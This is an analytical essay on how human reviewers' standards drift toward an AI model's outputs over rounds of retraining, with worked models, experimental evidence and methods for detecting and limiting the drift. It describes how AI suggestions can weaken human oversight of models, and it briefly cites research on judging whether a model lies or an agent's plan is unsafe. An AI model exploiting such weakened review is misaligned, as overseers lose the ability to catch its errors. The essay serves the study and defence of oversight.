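Suppose a model scores online comments from 0 (harmless) to 100 (hateful). For a certain kind of joke, people working alone would give an average score of 40, and the model gives 60. Call the people's score h, for human standard, and the model's score m. In each round, people review the model's scores and the company trains a new model on the results. A simple description of one round is

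new m = h + a(m − h)

new h = h + b(m − h).

Here a is the share of the gap between model and people that reviewers leave uncorrected, and b is the share of that gap by which people's own standard moves towards the model during the round. The value of a is 1 if reviewers accept every score and 0 if they always replace it with their own. Schroeder and colleagues measured a shift in labels people gave while looking at suggestions, so that shift counts towards a. Only a change that people carry over to items without a suggestion counts towards b.

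Subtracting the second line from the first gives

new gap = (a − b) × old gap.

The gap shrinks by the same factor each round, and people move by b times whatever gap is left. Over all rounds, the human standard therefore moves by

b × [1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + …] = b/(1 − a + b)

of the initial gap.

If b is zero and a is below 1, lax reviewing slows the correction, but the model still ends up at the original human score of 40. The gap falls below a tenth of its initial size after 5 rounds with a = 0.6 and after 22 rounds with a = 0.9.

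If b is above zero, people and model meet somewhere in between. This is what happens with a = 0.9 and b = 0.05:

| Round | Human standard | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 41 | 58 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 45.4 | 49.3 |
| In the long run | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The human standard has moved 33% of the way toward the model's original score. With a = 0.6 and the same b, it moves only 11% of the way, and the standard and the model's score meet at 42.2. Reviewers are equally impressionable in both cases, but when they accept more of the model's scores, the model stays wrong for longer and they see more of its wrong scores. By the end they find nothing to correct, although the score is well above the one they would have given at the start.

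If a = 1 for some kind of error, the model never improves on it. The model keeps scoring the joke 60, and if b is even slightly above zero, people eventually score it 60 too.

The value of *a* differs between kinds of error. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people let through 18% of wrong digits but 69% of misapplied rules. If *b* were 0.05 for both, movement in the human standard would close about 6% of the gap for wrong digits and 14% for misapplied rules. Averaging *a* over the whole job would hide this difference.

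The model also assumes that training reproduces the average of the reviewed labels, which is reasonable for scores but not always for choices between answers. If a translation system reproduced the proportions in its training data, the mistranslation of "muss nicht", which reviewers accept 60% of the time, would fall from 60% of the reviewed labels to 36%, then to 22%, and eventually disappear. A system that always gives its most likely translation would keep making the error every time. For that system, any acceptance rate above one half has the same effect as a = 1, even if reviewers' standards never change.

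### Chains of learners

A related result comes from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), which studies chains of learners in which each hears examples from the previous learner and produces examples for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, which is how probable it considers each possible language before hearing any examples. It updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule after hearing the examples, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

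Griffiths and Kalish proved that, after enough learners in a chain, the chance that a learner speaks a particular language equals that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain started with.

For example, suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 70%. Each learner hears one example from the previous speaker, and it points to that speaker's language 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that the first learner speaks A is 28%. For the next two learners it is 45% and 55%, and it keeps rising towards 70%, because the prior affects every learner's choice while the first speaker's example directly affects only the first learner.

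A model trained only on its predecessor's outputs might similarly drift towards whatever its design and training method make easy to learn. In Griffiths and Kalish's account, a learner's prior includes everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, so a chain of such models could move away from the first model's answers as well as from the human ones.

The theorem requires that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way, and get data only from the learner before them. They must also choose each language in proportion to its probability. Finally, the chain must not have several languages that learners can never leave once they adopt them, because the language they got stuck in would then depend on the starting point.

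Each correction by a reviewer adds information from outside the chain. This breaks the theorem's condition about data, so the prior alone no longer determines the result. In the two-line model, this outside information is the share 1 − a of the gap that reviewers remove. The theorem therefore describes retraining without effective review, and it becomes less relevant as reviewers correct more.

The earlier result also depends on learners picking languages in proportion to their probability. If learners always choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on the prior and on how much information passes between them. In the case above, they would adopt whichever language the example pointed to, and each language would end up with half of the learners despite the 70% prior for A. If the prior for A were 95%, they would choose A after any example, and B would disappear. A translation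 system that always gives its top answer is more like these learners, so a preference in the system may have no effect or may eliminate the alternatives.

### How far people's own standards move

The best evidence on the value of b comes from experiments in which people judge something before seeing the machine's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people first looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers classified groups as sad 65% of the time.

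Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers matter most because they gave them before they could copy the network's. Before seeing any of the network's answers, these people had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Their first answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks of trials and 61.4% in the last. Within one session, they had moved about three quarters of the way from their own standard to the network's.

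People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no reliable change, partly because those answers, at about 55% "sad", contained less bias to pick up. The stated source also mattered, since the share of "sad" answers rose only to 55.3% when Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's.

The experiment also revealed a problem with the first line of the two-line model. The network amplified the bias in its training labels about fivefold, from 3 points to 15. If training did this in every round, the gap would grow unless reviewers removed roughly 80% of it each time. The amplification came from noise in the labels. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on mostly accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, it reproduced the 3 points, but when they used random labels with that bias, it answered "sad" every time. Inconsistent reviewers could therefore do more damage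 than their average error suggests, at least with a model that learns to give the majority answer.

People's judgments shifted much less in a second task, where they estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After 30 trials with it, the bias in people's own estimates grew by about 2 points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up over five blocks, the bias averaged about 5 points and was still growing.

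In both tasks, people still saw the algorithm's answers between their own. A stricter test is to remove the algorithm. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) did this in a simulated medical task and found that people kept making the AI's errors without it. Later experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured how much of the error remained.

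In the last of these, 243 people decided whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones, which determined whether an imaginary patient had a disease. The AI gave wrong advice on all ten images with a 60/40 mix of dark and light cells, and right advice on the other 50. The researchers warned one group that the AI might make errors, and gave a control group the same warning but no help from the AI. After these 60 images, they switched the AI off for 25 more, five of which had the 60/40 mix.

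| Group | Errors on 60/40 images, first part | Errors on 60/40 images, AI off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The AI was wrong on all of these images, and the control group was wrong on 6% of them. After the AI was removed, the error rate of people who had received no warning was still about a fifth of the way from the control group's rate to the AI's, and significantly higher than the control group's. The warned group's error rate was not significantly higher than the control group's, but it also didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group's, so the benefit of the warning is less certain than it appears from the table.

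This is fairly strong evidence that b can be above zero, because the task was easy enough that people who had never used the AI made few mistakes. In the unwarned group, 81% said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, but this didn't stop them from picking up its particular mistake.

The experiment is poor evidence about how large b is in a real job. The task took about 13 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Glickman and Sharot say that how long such effects last still needs research. They could fade overnight, in which case b between two rounds of training would be close to zero. They could also build up over months of daily exposure, which an experiment this short can't show. The 0.05 in the worked example is only illustrative.

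A little evidence comes from outside these tasks. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions moved towards the views the model suggested. The second study is closer to what alignment training depends on, because raters contribute their opinions when a question has no factual answer.

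### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In the two-line model, people and machine end up somewhere between their starting points. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how both people and machine could end up confidently wrong even if neither was biased at the start.

In one model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each takes private measurements with random errors and consults an AI that combines everyone's stated beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count the evidence again when they receive its next answer.

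Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy. Each time evidence travels to the AI and back, its influence in the group is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this is above 1, early random errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong value. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and one AI, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak requirement.

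The condition for lock-in may be harder to meet than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave all 100 people together the weight of a single source, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The theorem shows that double counting can lock in an error, but nobody has measured the weights that determine whether real systems are above the threshold.

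Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But nobody in the simulation received new evidence, so it can't show whether a locked-in belief would persist when evidence contradicted it. Copies of a language model may also be easier to persuade than people.

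Their real-world data come from WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, particularly on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

The researchers also looked at the dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. If a feedback loop exists, a version trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss of variety. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates they could test, though the result for one of the GPT-3.5 versions didn't hold up well on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, whom they followed individually, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

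Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. A new model version differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data, and people may use it for different tasks. A fall in variety also doesn't show that users have moved towards the model's opinions. The data are compatible with b above zero on moral and political questions, but they don't measure b, and they come from users who were chatting rather than reviewing labels.

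### Fresh data and people's choices

Other results suggest that repeated training on a model's own outputs can go well if people choose which outputs to keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, starts from image generators that offer several pictures and let the user pick one. It proves that if people's picks follow a fixed scoring rule, retraining on them raises the expected score to its maximum, so the model moves towards people's preferences while those preferences stay the same. The paper also gives conditions under which adding some real data in each round keeps training stable.

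A person who picks the best of several outputs has compared them, while a reviewer who accepts a single draft may not have read it. Picking also helps only if one of the alternatives is correct and the user chooses it. If all four drafts of a translation say "must not", the user can't select "need not", and if only the clumsiest draft is correct, the user may well prefer another. The proof shows that the model comes to produce what people choose, which isn't always accurate.

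The proof also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, instead let preferences drift towards the model's average output, much as b does in the two-line model. They prove that if the model trains only on outputs that users picked, any type of output with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only type the model produces, and people's preferences settle on it too.

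Researchers simulated this with a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. When the simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, the share of cats rose in the same way. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model each round in these runs, so most of the change must have come from repeated selection. The model had arguably learnt what its users liked, but it had also nearly stopped producing anything else.

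Fresh data prevented this when 90% of each round's training data came from real pictures. The categories then stayed roughly even, whichever one the users had preferred at first. With 50% real pictures, the four categories the researchers wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8% each after 20 rounds, compared with 10% in an even split.

Wei and colleagues also proved that with enough fresh data, the system always settles in the same place, wherever it starts. The proof requires much more fresh data than the experiments used. Even if users had hardly any preferences, more than five sixths of the data would have to be fresh. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, only about one output in ten billion could be user-picked. Wei and colleagues say that these limits reflect the worst case and that the share of user-picked outputs can be larger in practice. The evidence that a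 practical amount of fresh data works therefore comes from the experiments, which used simulated users and mostly one run per setting.

A small amount of real data may not make up for badly selected training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested deliberate manipulation of a share of the preference data and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. Reviewers miss errors unintentionally, but their misses are also systematic, so a little fresh data might not outweigh them either.

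In the two-line model, the outcome depends on who supplies the fresh data. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, people and model converged on 46.7. If 10% of the training labels now come from people who have never worked with the model and still give the joke a 40, the reviewers' standard rises to about 43.6 after 11 rounds, then falls, and in the long run they and the model settle at 40. The return is slow, with half of the shift still present in round 45.

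If the reviewers themselves supply this 10% instead, labelling without suggestions, their blind labels reflect whatever standard they have by then. These labels correct the model faster, lowering a from 0.9 to 0.81, but nothing moves the reviewers back toward their original standard. The reviewers and the model settle at 44.2. Hiding the suggestion removes its effect on the current label but doesn't undo what the reviewer has already learnt from earlier suggestions.

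### Error or learning

The analysis so far assumes that the human standard is right and the model is wrong. If the model is right, the same equations describe people learning. Suppose the joke deserves a 60. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, both sides still end up at 46.7, but now people have moved a third of the way to the correct score, and the model has lost two thirds of its advantage through review. The company would have done better to let reviewers change the labels less.

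Glickman and Sharot found that people can learn from an accurate algorithm. When people worked with one that always gave the correct share of moving dots, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They made each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they had become better at the task, not just copied its answers.

The accurate algorithm and the biased one changed people's estimates by about the same amount, so a shift toward a model's answers is no evidence that the model was right. People's own impressions don't help much either, since participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

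A person can learn both a skill and a mistake from the same model. Vicente and Matute's AI was right about 50 images out of 60, and a beginner could have learnt a lot from it while also learning to misjudge the other ten. If a model is more accurate than its reviewers on average, the reviewers probably improve overall by moving towards it. But they also become less likely to catch the model's remaining errors, because they now make the same ones.

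For many labels, someone can eventually find out the correct answer. An annotator who doubts an emissions figure can open the company's report, and a bug in accepted code may crash the program. Alignment training often has no such answer to check against. When a company trains a chatbot to be tactful, or to judge when honesty matters more than kindness, the target is what people prefer on reflection. Qiu and colleagues point out that current methods treat people's feedback about these preferences as something the model cannot influence.

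Suppose a model tends to be blunt with users who describe a bad business plan, and raters at first prefer gentler replies. After a year of comparing the model's replies, the raters prefer blunt ones. They may have seen enough examples to realise that a gentle reply can leave someone to lose their savings, in which case holding the model to their first preferences would make it worse. Or they may just have got used to blunt replies, and the training data no longer reflects their original sense of tact, which was the reason for asking people.

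The experiment with faces shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. People moved towards the network's answers even though it had no insight that they lacked and had only exaggerated a small bias in other people's noisy answers. Glickman and Sharot note that this could still be rational, since someone who has good reason to think an AI is better at a task should learn from it. Careful raters could therefore adopt a model's mistaken values if they had come to trust it on questions where they could check its answers.

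Some preferences can be partly checked against results. A company could find out whether users who received blunt replies dropped their bad plans, and whether they were later glad of the advice. This would provide evidence about the effects of bluntness that doesn't depend on the raters' familiarity with the model. It would not settle how much hurt feelings should count against lost savings. The only standard for that is the raters' own judgement, which may have shifted, so there is no independent way to tell whether the shift was an improvement.

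## How to detect and limit the drift

A company can find out whether its reviewers' standard has changed, even when nobody can tell whether the new standard is better than the old one. It can't do so from the figures it probably already has: how many outputs reviewers accept, how much they edit and how often they agree with one another.

### Why the usual figures can't show it

The share of outputs that reviewers change depends on three things at once:

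share changed = p × c + (1 − p) × f

The correction rate, or the share of all outputs that reviewers change, equals pc + (1 − p)f, where p is the machine's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and f is the share of right outputs that they change. A log records only the correction rate, so a fall could come from a better machine (a lower p), a laxer threshold (a lower c and f) or poorer detection (a lower c alone). The acceptance rate is 100% minus the correction rate, so it can't distinguish these causes either.

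The edit rate measures how much reviewers retyped, but not whether they needed to. Agreement between reviewers rises when a better machine gives them less to disagree about, but also when they all follow the same suggestion.

If a person's own answer would have matched the AI's, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). They therefore need a baseline of judgements that the AI has not influenced.

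### Labelling a random share blind

One way to get that baseline is to have the software hide the machine's label from the reviewer on a random sample of items, say one in ten, while still storing it. The sample should be random because reviewers who choose for themselves may take the easy items. The company then compares how often the final label matches the machine's on the blind items and on the rest. The gap between the two rates measures how far a visible suggestion sways reviewers.

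This comparison misses reviewers who have absorbed the machine's standard and apply it even when they can't see a suggestion. To catch that, the company also needs people who have never worked with the machine to label the same blind items under the same instructions. Here are some invented rates of agreement with the machine:

| | Reviewers, suggestion shown | Reviewers, blind | Newcomers, blind |
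|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| A year later, if the machine improved | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| A year later, if the reviewers moved | 94% | 85% | 75% |

The reviewers' figures are identical in the last two rows, so only the newcomers' labels can distinguish the two explanations. Newcomers may also disagree with reviewers because they know less, so someone has to look at the disputed items before concluding that the reviewers have drifted. Once newcomers start reviewing, they no longer work as a comparison, so the company needs new ones for each check.

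Blind labels can also help a company decide whether it needs people to label everything. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. If the annotators had seen the model's labels, or had drifted towards its standard over the years, the model would pass too easily.

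Blind labelling takes longer, which can lead researchers to give it up. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, then trained smaller models on its labels. To check the labels, two annotators first reviewed 40 texts with the model's answers visible. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the answers for another 160 texts.

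If agreement changed so little, the suggestions may not have influenced these annotators much, and the decision was reasonable. But Langner and colleagues don't report how much agreement fell, and 40 texts and two annotators are little evidence for ruling out an effect that other studies have found to be large. In the final comparison, both annotators agreed slightly more with the model (0.82 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with each other (0.79). This could mean that the model's labels were a good summary of what readers think, or that seeing those labels had shifted both annotators' judgments towards them.

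The researchers could also have compromised by hiding the answers for one text in ten. This would have given them 16 blind texts out of the 160, with 24 judgements on each. If blind labelling takes 50% longer, it would have added only about 5% to the total time.

### Planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch

Seeded errors directly measure how many of the machine's errors reviewers catch, whereas blind labels only show where the reviewers and the machine differ. The company collects real mistakes that the machine has made, confirms them with an expert, and puts them into the queue in place of correct outputs. It counts how many of these mistakes the reviewers correct and how many known-correct outputs they change. Afterwards it removes the seeded items, since any that reviewers missed would otherwise become training data.

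The planted mistakes should be the kinds the machine actually makes. People in the emissions experiment caught wrong digits far more often than misapplied rules, so a company that planted only wrong digits would greatly overestimate its reviewers. To keep the batches equally hard, a company can collect one large pool of errors at the start and divide it randomly between periods.

The number of seeded errors needed in each period is approximately

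n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] ÷ (c₁ − c₂)²,

where c₁ and c₂ are the catch rates in the two periods. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

A fall to 60% would take only about 80 seeded errors per period to detect, but a fall to 75% would take about 1,090. The formula also assumes that each catch is independent of the others, so if a few very different reviewers see most of the errors, the company needs more of them. And 290 is the number for one comparison. Following each reviewer separately would take 290 errors per person in each period, so most organisations can only follow a team. (In the invented table above, telling 85% from 75% would take about 250 items from each group.)

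Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common. Suppose the machine gets 1% of 10,000 outputs wrong and the company plants 290 more errors, which raises the error rate to 3.9%. The careful reviewer from the earlier calculation has a sensitivity of 2, and for them a missed error is ten times as bad as making a correction. Their best cut-off lets through 58% of errors when the error rate is 1%, but only 31% when it is 3.9%. If the reviewer adjusts to the new rate, the company will measure a catch rate of 69%, although the rate without seeding would be 42%.

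The reviewer would also catch more of the machine's real errors, about 69 of the 100 instead of 42. But they would change about 640 correct outputs instead of about 140, so a company shouldn't assume that using seeding to keep people alert has no downside. Spreading the 290 errors over 100,000 outputs would raise the error rate only to about 1.3%. If that takes too long, the company can at least keep the seeding rate the same in every period, so that seeding doesn't cause an apparent change.

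If the company tells reviewers their results, it should report needless changes as well as missed errors, since one-sided feedback can shift their threshold.

### Bringing back old items

Re-review keeps the machine's output constant by using the same outputs twice. The company saves a random sample of the machine's original outputs, along with each reviewer's decision. Some months later, it mixes those outputs, without the old corrections, into the same reviewers' normal work.

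Suppose reviewers see 500 old items again and make the same decision on 458. Of the other 42, they now accept 30 outputs that they once changed and change 12 that they once accepted. If they were merely inconsistent, the two numbers should be about equal. A split as uneven as 30 to 12 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the reviewers have probably become more lenient.

The sample must include outputs that reviewers originally accepted. If the company brought back only outputs that reviewers had corrected, their decisions could change only from correcting to accepting, and ordinary inconsistency would look like growing leniency.

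Re-review can miss drift if reviewers remember items and repeat their old decisions, and it can't show which of two decisions was right. It takes one extra review per item, or 500 here, and doesn't need an expert to confirm the errors in advance.

### Warnings and alternative answers

A design meant to reduce drift can change how often people follow a machine without making them better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that compared designs using an AI that was right 75% of the time. The designs affected how often people followed the AI's advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so making them more suspicious would probably have made their decisions worse.

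Warning reviewers about the danger is easy, but it has mostly failed. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six analysts to assign topics to passages from school improvement plans. Each analyst labelled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

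| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The suggestions raised agreement with the model by nearly 19 percentage points, and the warning lowered it by only two. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts worked fastest after a warning because they were still anchoring on the suggestions and perhaps reading less critically. However, the analysts all did the plans with a warning last, so practice could explain the speed. They may also have become used to following the suggestions by then, which would have made any warning less effective.

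Discussion may have helped more. In an earlier stage, six analysts listed topics in pairs, one pair without the model's suggestions, and then all six spent an hour agreeing on a final list. Five of the 13 topics on that list were missing from the model's list. There was only one such meeting, and no comparison with a group in which everyone had started from the suggestions, so this is weak evidence at most.

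Other warnings have done little better. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that an AI fact-checker could be wrong, but they still relied too much on its verdicts. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with tissue images, a warning hardly reduced people's errors while the AI was advising them, although it may have reduced the errors that remained after the advice stopped.

Showing people more than one possible answer may not help them correct an AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, but they gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly on questions the AI had got wrong.

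A larger study found that people caught fewer of the AI's errors with this kind of help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Some people saw up to three candidate answers in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred. The overall accuracy of three-person panels hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

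In the test on lying, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the model's ranking, so its preferred answer presumably came with the more convincing explanation. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between kinds of help don't establish cause and effect. They also found that people who took much longer were not consistently more accurate, so giving reviewers more time isn't a reliable remedy either.

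### Asking for a judgement first

If people answer before they see the machine's suggestion, it can't influence that first answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar ideas with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. The others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The paper calls these methods cognitive forcing functions and pools the three for most comparisons.

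| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. It made almost no difference overall, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72% without forcing). If a machine is wrong only 3% of the time, that small loss could easily outweigh the gain on its errors. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

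People found the forcing designs more complex, though they didn't like them significantly less on average. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks its labelling tool based on reviewers' preferences may choose badly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

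In a later study, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people write training data by answering employees' questions from a company document, with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. One of the three forcing designs asked them to write their own answer before seeing the model's. Forcing improved the overall quality of the data but did not significantly reduce the harm done by invented content. People often added the model's text to an answer they had already got right, even when the two conflicted. For example, someone might correctly write that the company pays for home internet, then paste in a sentence that says it doesn't.

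A company can avoid this by storing the first answer separately and not letting the annotator revise it. Duolingo, the language-learning company, does something similar in *WhoSaidIt*. Annotators label each text before anyone considers the model's output. A senior expert then reviews some of the cases where the annotator's label differs from the model's, along with a random selection of others. If a case remains ambiguous, the annotator's label stands. This reverses the usual default, because the person's answer is kept unless someone finds good reason to change it.

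Duolingo did not compare this with labels from people who saw the suggestions first, so its effect is untested. The best guide to the time it adds is the extra 50% that Langner and colleagues' annotators needed without suggestions, plus the expert's time. Any organisation that collects first answers this way also gets its blind labels without further work. The random checks matter because when the annotator and the model make the same error, there is no disagreement to investigate.

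### Showing evidence without a verdict

A tool can also search for evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was least confident, raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Of the nine kinds of help the researchers tested, only this one significantly improved accuracy. Search results without the quotations made no clear difference, nor did a pair of opposing arguments.

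Every kind of help made raters slower, and raters with the quotations spent much longer on each sentence than those working alone. The benefit of the quotations also disappeared in the later round with more practised raters, so it may be largest for people who are new to a task. Even raters who could double their hourly pay by being accurate still relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdict when it was wrong.

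*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, also found that showing people an AI's written reasoning made them more likely to err when the AI was wrong. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on this. Highlights may be safer because they mark a passage without giving reasons for an answer. In Sarti and colleagues' translation experiment, highlights helped professionals correct more planted errors.

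Evidence that an AI has chosen can still mislead if the AI searched for the wrong thing. Some judgements, such as whether a chatbot's reply is tactful, also can't be settled by quoting a website. As of October 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed evidence-only help and judging first as promising ideas to try, particularly on answers that a model gets confidently wrong.

### Making acceptance as much work as correction

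If accepting a machine label takes one click and correcting it takes a minute of typing, a tool could even out the effort by making people enter the label themselves in both cases. No experiment described here tests this by changing only the effort of accepting.

The closest comparison is between the listed and highlighted tags in Schroeder and colleagues' vaccine study. Selecting each tag from a list took about 12 seconds longer per excerpt and led to fewer unanimous labels, but most annotators still followed most of the suggestions. The Greek teachers, who had to type a mark either way, also left much of the error uncorrected. Requiring equal effort to accept or change a label may therefore prevent some careless acceptance, but it does little for people persuaded by the suggestion.

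Making corrections easier instead would probably bring more needless changes as well as more useful ones, judging by the emissions experiment.

### Rotating reviewers and auditing streaks

*Habituation at the Gate*, a study of people reviewing AI agents' code, recommends three measures against rising approval rates: rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agents' changes, rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects. The study did not test these measures or estimate their cost.

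Rotating reviewers should help if people recover their old standard while doing other work. If they don't, rotation only spreads the same exposure over more people. New reviewers also know less about the project, so they may take longer and may miss errors that depend on code elsewhere.

An audit of streaks has to account for the machine's error rate. If 3% of outputs contain errors, about 22% of all stretches of 50 outputs contain none (0.97 multiplied by itself 50 times), and a perfect reviewer would approve every output in them. It is therefore reasonable to check long streaks, but only the second inspection can show whether the reviewer missed anything. Auditors should inspect some ordinary stretches too, because a reviewer who occasionally changes a comma can miss errors without ever building up a streak.

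Showing people their approval rates together with defects adds some information about quality, but that information often arrives late, if at all. A company with enough reviewers could find out sooner whether rotation helps by randomly assigning half of them to it and planting the same errors in both groups' work. It would need about 290 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 70%.
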